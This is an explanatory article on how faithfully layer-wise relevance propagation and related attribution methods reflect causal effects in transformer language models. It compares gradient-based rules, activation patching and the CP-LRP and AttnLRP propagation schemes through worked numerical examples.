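# How faithfully relevance propagation explains the causal workings of transformers

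## Attribution, intervention and the meaning of faithfulness

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. These methods start with a single number that the network has computed, such as its score for one possible next word, and use a set of rules to divide it backward, layer by layer, among the internal components and input tokens that contributed to it. Researchers apply them to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, for two purposes. Some want to know which words of a prompt and which parts of the model led to an answer. Others train a transformer to predict some data, then use the relevance scores to work out which variables in the data influence which others.

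Both uses treat the scores as evidence about causes. But a relevance score is calculated from an undisturbed run of the model, and a causal claim is about what would happen if something were different, so checking the score requires changing something and observing the output. How well the score matches the observed effect depends on the propagation rule, the model and, more than one might expect, exactly what is changed.

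### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector, called its embedding. Every layer then adds the outputs of an attention block and a feedforward block, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, to the vector at each position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

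Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work side by side. For position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it uses two more matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head's output is

$$\Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O, \qquad a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

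where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. An earlier token can therefore affect the head by two routes: it supplies a value, and its key shifts the weights on all the values. Relevance methods for transformers differ largely in how they treat the route through the weights.

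The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries after the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations, and each one scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Modern models normalise the vector before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The division makes every entry depend on all the others, but the normalisation becomes linear (up to a constant) if the divisor is held fixed at its observed value.

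After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Many studies therefore explain a logit difference, the logit of one token minus the logit of another. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", explaining the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits isolates why the model scores one city above the other. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general increase in the scores of city names, cancels out.

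### Scores for contributions

An attribution is a score for how much an input or internal component contributed to a chosen output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for inputs: given a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ that stands for absence, an attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature. The simplest recipe multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

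$$\text{gradient}\times\text{input}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A token's score is the sum of the products of gradient and input over the entries of its embedding. In a linear model without a constant term, the scores add up exactly to the output. In other models they can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x)=1-\max(1-x,\,0)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the slope and the score at $x=2$ are both zero.

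Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, which gives $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the true change. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims for a similar balance using local rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect if the scores are meant to explain how the output depends on the input, but less clearly so if they are meant to explain the internal computation, since two networks may well compute the same function in different ways.

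Attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with both baselines at 0 and inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be introduced, gives each of them one half. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every such method builds in choices about what absence means or what quantity to conserve. They also distinguish attribution from the effect of an intervention, which most attribution methods do not compute.

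### Changing the model's inputs and activations

The most direct intervention on an input is leave-one-out, which removes one token or replaces it with a neutral substitute and records the change in output. In the $\min$ example, setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, so both inputs score 1 and the scores sum to twice the output.

Ablation replaces the activation of a component inside the model, such as a head or neuron. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, zero is an arbitrary value for an activation and can push the model far from its usual states. Mean ablation stays closer to those states and removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is an English question, for example, mean ablation preserves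 the component's contribution to handling English questions.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. With $LD$ for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the effect of the patch is

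$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean answer completely.

The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one locates components that handle the language. Cruder corruption can produce very different results. When Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's embedding produced a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one produced no clear peak, and across their settings the peak value under noise was two to five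 times the value under replacement.

The result of a patching experiment also depends on its direction. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a behaviour needs components A and B together. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back and corrupting A alone does not break it. Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual head. In one case the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving only 30% visible. A high relevance score next to a small ablation effect therefore does not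 always mean that the score is wrong.

Relevance scores are appealing largely because one backward pass scores every component at once, while interventions require many runs of the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) puts the number at one run per component, and at $2^n$ runs for a complete account of $n$ components that interact. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so it is easy to test each head separately but infeasible to test every combination.

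### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of the explanation. Nor should the tests rely on human labels for the right answer, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as faithful as explanations of correct ones.

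In practice, attributions that look plausible to people do not seem to be reliably more faithful to the model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared three language models' attributions with the words that human annotators had marked as important. Overlap with the human choices had almost no correlation with the results of intervention tests (below 0.04 in absolute value), although about 400 examples per model were too few to exclude a weak one. In the paper's running example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", one method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", while another highlights "a" and "movie". The second answer looks odd, but a model could in principle rely on function words, in which case that answer would be faithful. In the four cases of this kind that the paper examined, the function words did worse in intervention tests than every random selection of words, which gives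 grounds for rejecting those explanations.

No intervention gives direct access to "the model's reasoning", however. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats all faithfulness tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this dependence into the definition. For them an attribution is faithful only with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it must meet two conditions. The first is agreement: the change in the logit that the scores predict, $\hat\Delta\ell$, must match the change $\Delta\ell$ that an actual intervention from the family produces,

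$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi.$$

The second is validity: training must have prepared the model for the altered states, so that its response is not mere extrapolation.

The $\min$ function shows why the definition must include the family. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Integrated gradients, with scores 1 and 0, correctly predicts the effects of removing $x_1$ and of removing both, but wrongly predicts that removing $x_2$ does nothing. Leave-one-out scores are correct for each single removal but predict twice the true effect for the pair. No two additive scores can predict all three effects correctly. The best compromise gives each input a score of two thirds and is off by one third in every case. Whether that counts as faithful depends on $\xi$, in keeping with Jacovi and Goldberg's call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than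 a yes-or-no property.

Validity is the harder condition to meet for ordinary language models. Madsen and colleagues trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. Most language models were never trained on sentences with masked tokens, let alone with a head fixed at zero. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out most of the tests in the literature, so it is more useful as a matter of degree. Swapping one landmark for another leaves an ordinary sentence, but a patched run combines activations from two prompts, and perhaps no single prompt would produce that combination.

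Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of intervention can affect results. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For attention scores from a Llama-3.2 model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen tokens did better 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching the intervention moved 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset across the study's threshold for positive evidence. The study used attention scores, not relevance scores, but the instability comes from the test and so affects any method evaluated with it. Similar results under both interventions,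 as with Qwen, are much better evidence than a high figure under only one.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state which quantity they are estimating and which interventions define it. If ablating some components reduces a model's refusals, the experiment supports a claim about that edit on the tested prompts, but it does not establish that those components are *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new prompts.

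### Two causal graphs, and another "faithfulness"

Researchers draw two kinds of causal graph from transformers. One kind represents the model's computation. Its nodes are heads, neurons or other components, and its edges carry activations between them. The program defines the full graph, but researchers still have to find the small part that matters for a given behaviour, and they can test a candidate part by patching.

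A data graph describes the world that the model has learned to predict. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast several time series together, then used relevance scores to infer which series drives which, and after what delay. In a model of weather records, an edge from rainfall to river level would mean that rain raises rivers. Patching inside the network cannot confirm that. Confirming it requires interventions on the system being modelled, or simulated data with known causes, which Wang and colleagues used. Even an attribution that describes the model perfectly can yield a false data graph if the model relies on a non-causal correlation.

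The word "faithfulness" adds to the confusion because it has a different meaning in causal discovery, the field that infers causes from data. There it means that every statistical independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph, so no real effect disappears through exact cancellation. "No-cancellation assumption" is a clearer name. The classic violation, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) credits to Hesslow, concerns birth control pills. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two effects balance exactly, pill use and thrombosis look unrelated. In a similar case from *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), $Y=\alpha X+\epsilon_Y$ and $Z=\beta Y-\alpha\beta X+\epsilon_Z$, where the $\epsilon$ terms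 are independent noise. Substituting for $Y$ gives $Z=\beta\epsilon_Y+\epsilon_Z$, which does not contain $X$ even though $X$ causes $Z$ by two routes.

Wang and colleagues adopt the faithfulness assumption and argue that exact cancellation almost never happens. This is true of idealised linear systems with unlimited data, but with limited data a near-cancellation is just as hard to detect as an exact one. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) finds that a stronger version of the assumption, which requires dependencies to be a minimum distance from zero, can be quite restrictive even with three variables. None of this is relevant to whether an attribution matches the model it describes.

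### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights alone do not show how much each token contributes to a head's output, although they are convenient to use as an attribution because they are positive, sum to one and are already computed by the model. The output is a sum of weights times values, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) uses this to explain why separator tokens in BERT, an early transformer, attracted very large weights even though changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of masked words. The same thing happens in recent models that process images and text. In most of the model families that *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines, a few image tokens receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the size of the head's output.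 Gemma-4 is the exception, because its heavily attended image tokens have values of ordinary size and the same attention pattern therefore contributes substantially to the output.

Attention weights are even harder to interpret in later layers. As Wang and colleagues note, each position there holds a mixture of many tokens, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word originally there. The weights also leave out the MLPs, and they are never negative, even when a head attends strongly to a token whose value vector lowers the logit being explained.

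Researchers still dispute how far this discredits attention as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) traces the argument to Jain and Wallace, who found that altering the attention weights often barely changes a classifier's predictions, and to Wiegreffe and Pinter, who replied that this does not fully rule out an explanatory role for attention. Basu and Chakraborty found that attention outperformed gradients on short film reviews. The weights therefore carry some information, but an attribution for a particular output must also account for the values and what later layers do with them.

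## How relevance is passed backward through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) accounts for the values, MLPs and later layers that attention weights leave out. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it before transformers existed, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), to show which pixels counted for or against an image classifier's label, such as "cat". Transformers contain several operations that the original rules handle badly, and current versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat those operations.

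### Conservation and the proportional rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, which many different formulas can satisfy. The relevance of the output is the output value itself. Every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and the portions it sends must add up to what it has. A neuron's own relevance is the sum of the portions that arrive from the layer above. Together these constraints give conservation, the property that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer:

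$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

The simplest way to divide a neuron's relevance is in proportion to what each input contributed on the forward run. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ and receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

An input that pushed against the overall sum receives relevance of the opposite sign.

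A small network shows the rule at work. It has inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, and it uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)=1,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad y=2h_1+h_2=5.$$

The output's relevance is 5. Neuron $h_1$ contributed 2 of it and $h_2$ contributed 3, so those are their relevances. Inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 2 and −1 to $h_1$, for a sum of 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. They contributed 2 and 1 to $h_2$, for a sum of 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The inputs' total relevances are 6 and −1, which add up to 5.

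Removing $x_2$ (setting it to zero) raises $y$ to 6, as its score of −1 predicts. Removing $x_1$ lowers $y$ from 5 to 1, a change of only 4, although its score is 6. The change is smaller than the score because $x_1-x_2$ becomes −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so $h_1$ switches off. If $h_1$ could go down to −1, $y$ would also fall to −1, and the change would be the full 6. LRP computes its shares from a run in which $h_1$ was on and doesn't account for the point at which $h_1$ stops responding.

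No conserving rule could have matched the effects of both removals here, because those effects, 4 and −1, add up to 3, while conserved scores must add up to 5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ also gives 6 and −1, because $h_1$ stays on along the whole straight path from the baseline to the input. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added gives 5 and 0.

Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition that conserves relevance is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Giving every pixel an equal share would conserve relevance, and so would giving all of it to the first pixel.

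### Biases, stabilisers and the γ-rule

The proportional rule needs some adjustment before it works in practice. Most linear layers add a constant, or bias, $b_j$, and the sum in the denominator can come close to zero. The ε-rule deals with both:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_h z_{hj}+b_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The bias now takes a share of the relevance and does not pass it on. Suppose $h_1$ in the small network had a bias of 1. Then $h_1$ would be 2, $y$ would be 7 and the relevance of $h_1$ would be 4. Its three contributions of 2, −1 and 1 would receive 4, −2 and 2. The inputs would end up with 6 and −1, as before, and the bias would keep the other 2.

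Whether the relevance assigned to biases breaks conservation depends on how it is counted. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows the original convention, which treats a bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of one and counts its share as preserved. The input tokens' scores still fall short of the output by that share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores sum to the logit only when all the model's biases are zero, so programmers can test their code by setting the biases to zero and checking that the two match. The inputs can also be made to receive all the relevance, but both ways of doing this can distort the scores. Spreading the bias's share among the inputs can make the scores explode, as happened in early transformer versions of the method, and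 leaving the bias out of the denominator can flip their signs.

An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance doesn't need to be divided. The identity rule passes all of it from the output back to the input.

The γ-rule favours contributions that agree with the neuron's overall sign. For a neuron with $z_j>0$ it is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_h z_{hj}^+}\,R_j,$$

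where $z^+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. At $\gamma=0$ this is the proportional rule. Applied to both hidden neurons of the small network, $\gamma=1$ changes the input scores from 6 and −1 to about 4.7 and 0.3. As $\gamma$ grows without limit they approach 4 and 1. The score of $x_1$ then equals the effect of removing it, but $x_2$ appears to support an output that it actually lowers.

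Researchers accept this distortion because it reduces the noise in scores calculated from slopes, which can vary erratically from one input to the next in deep networks. Achtibat and colleagues saw this noise in transformers that classify images but not in language models, so they use the ε-rule for language models and the γ-rule for most linear layers in image models. They searched for the $\gamma$ values that did best in a faithfulness test, and they warn that other models may need different values.

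### A Taylor expansion for each neuron

The original rules rested largely on judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a derivation. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus slope times distance. If the function is zero at the reference point $\tilde x$, which is then called a root, only the second part remains:

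$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

Each term in a Taylor expansion of the output can serve as the relevance of one input. This works poorly for a whole network because a suitable root is hard to find and the approximation can miss much of the output. Montavon and colleagues trained a small network to detect certain handwritten digits next to distracting ones, and a single expansion of the whole network lost a large fraction of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time instead. A ReLU neuron is linear where it is active, so an expansion from the edge of that region leaves nothing out.

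The choice of root determines the rule. Neuron $h_1$ in the small network reaches zero anywhere on the line $x_1=x_2$. The nearest such point to $(2,1)$ is $(1.5,1.5)$. The inputs differ from it by 0.5 and −0.5, and the slopes are 1 and −1, so each input receives half of the neuron's relevance. This is the $w^2$-rule, under which relevance follows the squared weights and ignores the sizes of the inputs. For inputs that cannot be negative, Montavon and colleagues lower only those with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero. That leads to the root $(1,1)$ and gives everything to $x_1$, which is the $z^+$-rule, the limit of the γ-rule for large $\gamma$. The origin is also a root, and it gives back the proportional contributions of 2 and −1. (A further variant, the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, keeps the root within the permitted range of pixel values.)

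All these splits conserve relevance, so the derivation does not single out one rule as correct. How relevance is divided depends on which input is chosen as the neuron's neutral state. The derivation also has two requirements that real models may not meet. Biases must be zero or negative, so that the origin is guaranteed to be a root, and one must know how a neuron's relevance depends on the activations below it. That dependence is known in a one-layer network, but in a deep network it also involves everything above the neuron, and Montavon and colleagues replace it with a simplified model.

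### Gradient times input with altered slopes

LRP is easier to compute than its rules suggest. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from gradient times input and apply the chain rule, which expresses the slope at one layer in terms of the slopes at the next. This turns the recipe into a propagation rule:

$$R_i=x_i\sum_j\frac{R_j}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

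In a linear layer, $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is the weight, and the formula becomes the ε-rule with $\epsilon=0$. The small network has slopes of 3 and −1 at $(2,1)$, so gradient times input also gives 6 and −1.

Gradient times input and the identity rule give different results at curved functions. One example is SiLU, an activation function common in recent language models, defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=1$ its output is about 0.73 but its slope is about 0.93, so gradient times input would pass on 27% more relevance than arrived. The identity rule passes on exactly what arrived. Software can implement this rule by replacing the slope with the ratio of output to input, here 0.73, treated as a constant. This changes the derivatives used on the backward pass but leaves the network's outputs the same.

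Ali and colleagues used this trick for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues later proved that similar substitutions reproduce all the rules used in the main transformer versions of LRP. Their code needs no small $\epsilon$ for linear layers because it doesn't divide by a sum that might be near zero there. It ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier toolbox that computed relevance explicitly at each layer.

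### What breaks in a transformer

Normalisation causes the most dramatic failure. If every entry of a vector doubles, so does the divisor, and the normalised vector stays the same. Gradient times input measures what happens when the whole input is scaled up slightly, so its scores add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues show that the part of the relevance that survives LayerNorm is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

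where $\epsilon$ is now the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$. The formula actually gives 99.9999%. After one such layer there would be practically no relevance left to explain.

The standard remedy is to hold the divisor fixed at its observed value. For example, dividing the vector $(3,4)$ by its length, 5, gives $(0.6,0.8)$. For the first output, 0.6, gradient times input gives the first entry a score of 0.384 and the second a score of −0.384, which sum to zero. With a fixed divisor, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output, so relevance is conserved. But the rule achieves this by ignoring the second entry's effect on the first output. Removing that entry would shorten the vector and raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

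Products of two activations cause the opposite problem, a doubling of total relevance. If $y=ab$, gradient times input gives the full amount $ab$ to each factor. A linear layer avoids this because it multiplies activations by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys to compute its weights, then multiplies the values by those weights.

There are two common ways to avoid the doubling, and both go back to work on LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. The first treats one factor as a constant and gives all the relevance to the other. The second, called the half-rule or uniform rule, gives each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues justify the half-rule with Shapley values. Starting from zero, the product stays at zero until both factors are present, so averaging over the two orders of adding them gives them equal credit. But removing either factor alone reduces the product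 to zero, so each factor's score is only half the effect of removing it. With more than two factors, the shares can also depend on the order of multiplication.

The softmax is nonlinear, and each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. It also gives nonzero outputs when every input is zero, since $N$ equal logits produce weights of $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that a bias term should absorb some of the relevance, because part of each weight does not come from the logits. Ali and colleagues avoid the issue by sending no relevance into the softmax.

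Many recent models have one more product in the MLP. In Llama 2 each MLP computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The first branch acts as a gate on the second. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the other branch is 4, so that their product is 2. Treating the gate as a constant gives all the relevance to the second branch, while the half-rule gives 1 to each. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many MLPs, add a softmax that weights the chosen ones, and so combine both difficulties.

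### One attention head under CP-LRP and AttnLRP

The two main transformer versions of LRP differ at these points. CP-LRP, by Ali and colleagues, treats attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, also passes it through the weights, the softmax, the queries and the keys.

Take a head that attends to two tokens. The attention logits, which are the inputs to the softmax, are $\ln 3$ and 0, and the weights are therefore 0.75 and 0.25. The values are single numbers, 4 and −4. The head's output is

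$$0.75\times4+0.25\times(-4)=3-1=2,$$

and its relevance is also 2.

CP-LRP divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms, so the values receive 3 and −1, and the query and keys receive nothing. These scores are exactly right for interventions on the values alone. Setting the first value to zero while keeping the weights fixed lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero raises it by 1. Blocking the head from attending to the first token lowers the output by 6, from 2 to −4, because the second token then gets all the attention. CP-LRP's scores don't include the effect of this change in the weights.

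AttnLRP applies the half-rule to each term. The values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the two attention weights. The relevance of the weights, which totals 1, then passes through the softmax. For logits $\ell_i$ and weights $a_i$ the rule is

$$R(\ell_i)=\ell_i\Big(R(a_i)-a_i\sum_jR(a_j)\Big).$$

The first logit receives $\ln3\times(1.5-0.75\times1)\approx0.82$. The second receives nothing because it is zero, and the remaining 0.18 stays in the bias term. The first logit is the product of the query and the first token's key, so the half-rule gives each of them 0.41. The values receive 1, which brings the total to 2. Plain gradient times input would have given 2 to the values and 1.65 each to the query and key, for a total of 5.3.

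The 0.18 of relevance lost to the bias term is all error from approximating a curve by a straight line, which is not quite what the argument about $1/N$ suggests. The constant part of the softmax contributes nothing here, because equal weights on values of 4 and −4 would give an output of zero.

This error becomes severe when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. With logits of 10 and 0, the output is almost 4, and AttnLRP assigns relevance of about 2 to the attention weights. Only about 0.002 of that reaches the logits, and the rest goes to the bias term. Yet lowering the first logit to zero would make the weights equal and reduce the output to zero. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated softmax blocks relevance, but note that the half sent through the values still gets past it. The attended token therefore keeps a substantial score, but the query and key that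 selected it get almost none.

The softmax rule can also divide relevance differently between tokens when the head behaves identically. Logits of 0 and $-\ln3$ produce the same weights as $\ln3$ and 0, since only the difference between logits matters. For the first pair, the rule would give nothing to the first logit and 0.82 to the second. The total is the same for both pairs, but the credit has moved from one token's key to the other's. Scores for individual keys therefore deserve more caution than the total that passes through the softmax.

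The zero logit also shows why earlier versions of LRP were unstable. Ding and colleagues first applied LRP to attention in 2017. In 2021, Voita, Sennrich and Titov used a version for machine translation that shared the softmax's bias term equally among its inputs, which would give the zero logit in the example a relevance of 0.09. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, also in 2021, combined LRP with gradients and attention maps and applied the identity rule to the softmax, which would give it −0.5. Under both rules, the zero logit receives nonzero relevance. The next step divides that relevance in proportion to contributions that add up to zero, so the scores become extremely large. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both softmax rules on Llama 2 with a question about Mount Everest, the scores reached about $10^{15}$ in size. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

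### The rules together

The table compares plain gradient times input with the two methods. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated MLPs, so CP-LRP's entry for them is an extension by Achtibat and colleagues. Early implementations of CP-LRP lacked the identity rule for activation functions, as Arras and colleagues point out, but later ones include it.

| Operation | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
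|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and additions | Proportional to contributions | ε-rule | ε-rule (γ-rule for most linear layers in image models) |
| Activation function | True slope | Identity rule | Identity rule |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | True slope; almost all relevance lost | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| Attention weights × values | Full amount to each | All to the values | Half to each |
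| Softmax in attention | True slope | Receives no relevance | True slope; a bias term absorbs the rest |
| Queries × keys | Full amount to each | Receive no relevance | Half to each |
| Gated MLP | Full amount to each branch | All to the ungated branch | Half to each branch |

In a typical language model, the backward pass starts from a logit or a logit difference and goes through the output matrix and the final normalisation to the residual stream. Wherever a block added its output to the stream, each entry's relevance splits between the block and the earlier stream in proportion to the two numbers that were added. The block's share goes back through the MLP or attention by the rules in the table and rejoins the stream below the block. Values and keys carry relevance to earlier positions, while queries and MLPs keep it at the same position. A token's score is the sum of the relevance over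 the entries of its embedding.

Deep Taylor decomposition can accommodate most of these rules, but only if different operations use different reference points. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax around the observed logits and keep the bias term, but they expand normalisation around zero and give the bias term back to the input. They do this because normalising a zero vector gives zero, while a softmax of zeros does not. This distinction is sensible, but the framework alone does not require it. The case for AttnLRP therefore depends heavily on experiments. In some tests it scored higher than CP-LRP, with the largest gains in models that have gated MLPs and routing. The difference was small in standard image transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when speed matters.

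### Relevance for position

None of these rules gives separate credit to word order. Attention by itself treats its input as an unordered set, so transformers need a positional encoding to represent each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance that belongs to the positional encoding. Their correction treats each input as a token paired with its position and gives both a score.

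The correction is simplest for models that add a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$. The ε-rule for additions divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ between them, and position receives

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}$$

for each entry. The same formula works whether the model learned its position vectors or computes them from sines and cosines. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, Bakish and colleagues found that position accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance. An explanation that reports only the embeddings' share leaves this out and breaks conservation. But one can also treat the sum of embedding and position as the input, as Ali and colleagues did in their own conservation test. Then nothing is lost, although each score mixes the effect of what the token is with the effect of where it stands.

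Most current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a second factor in a product, so the half-rule assigns it half the relevance of the rotated query or key. A separate store in each layer collects these amounts. The ordinary rule already passes all the relevance through the rotation, because rotating by a known angle is a linear operation. Giving half to position is therefore a decision about what should count as an input, not a repair to conservation.

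ALiBi, another encoding, changes each attention logit by an amount that depends on the distance $i-j$ between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues isolate that amount's relevance and divide it between the two position numbers with the rule for additions. For positions 10 and 8, position 10 receives 5 times that relevance and position 8 receives −4 times. For positions 110 and 108, the factors are 55 and −54, although the distance, and therefore the effect on attention, is the same.

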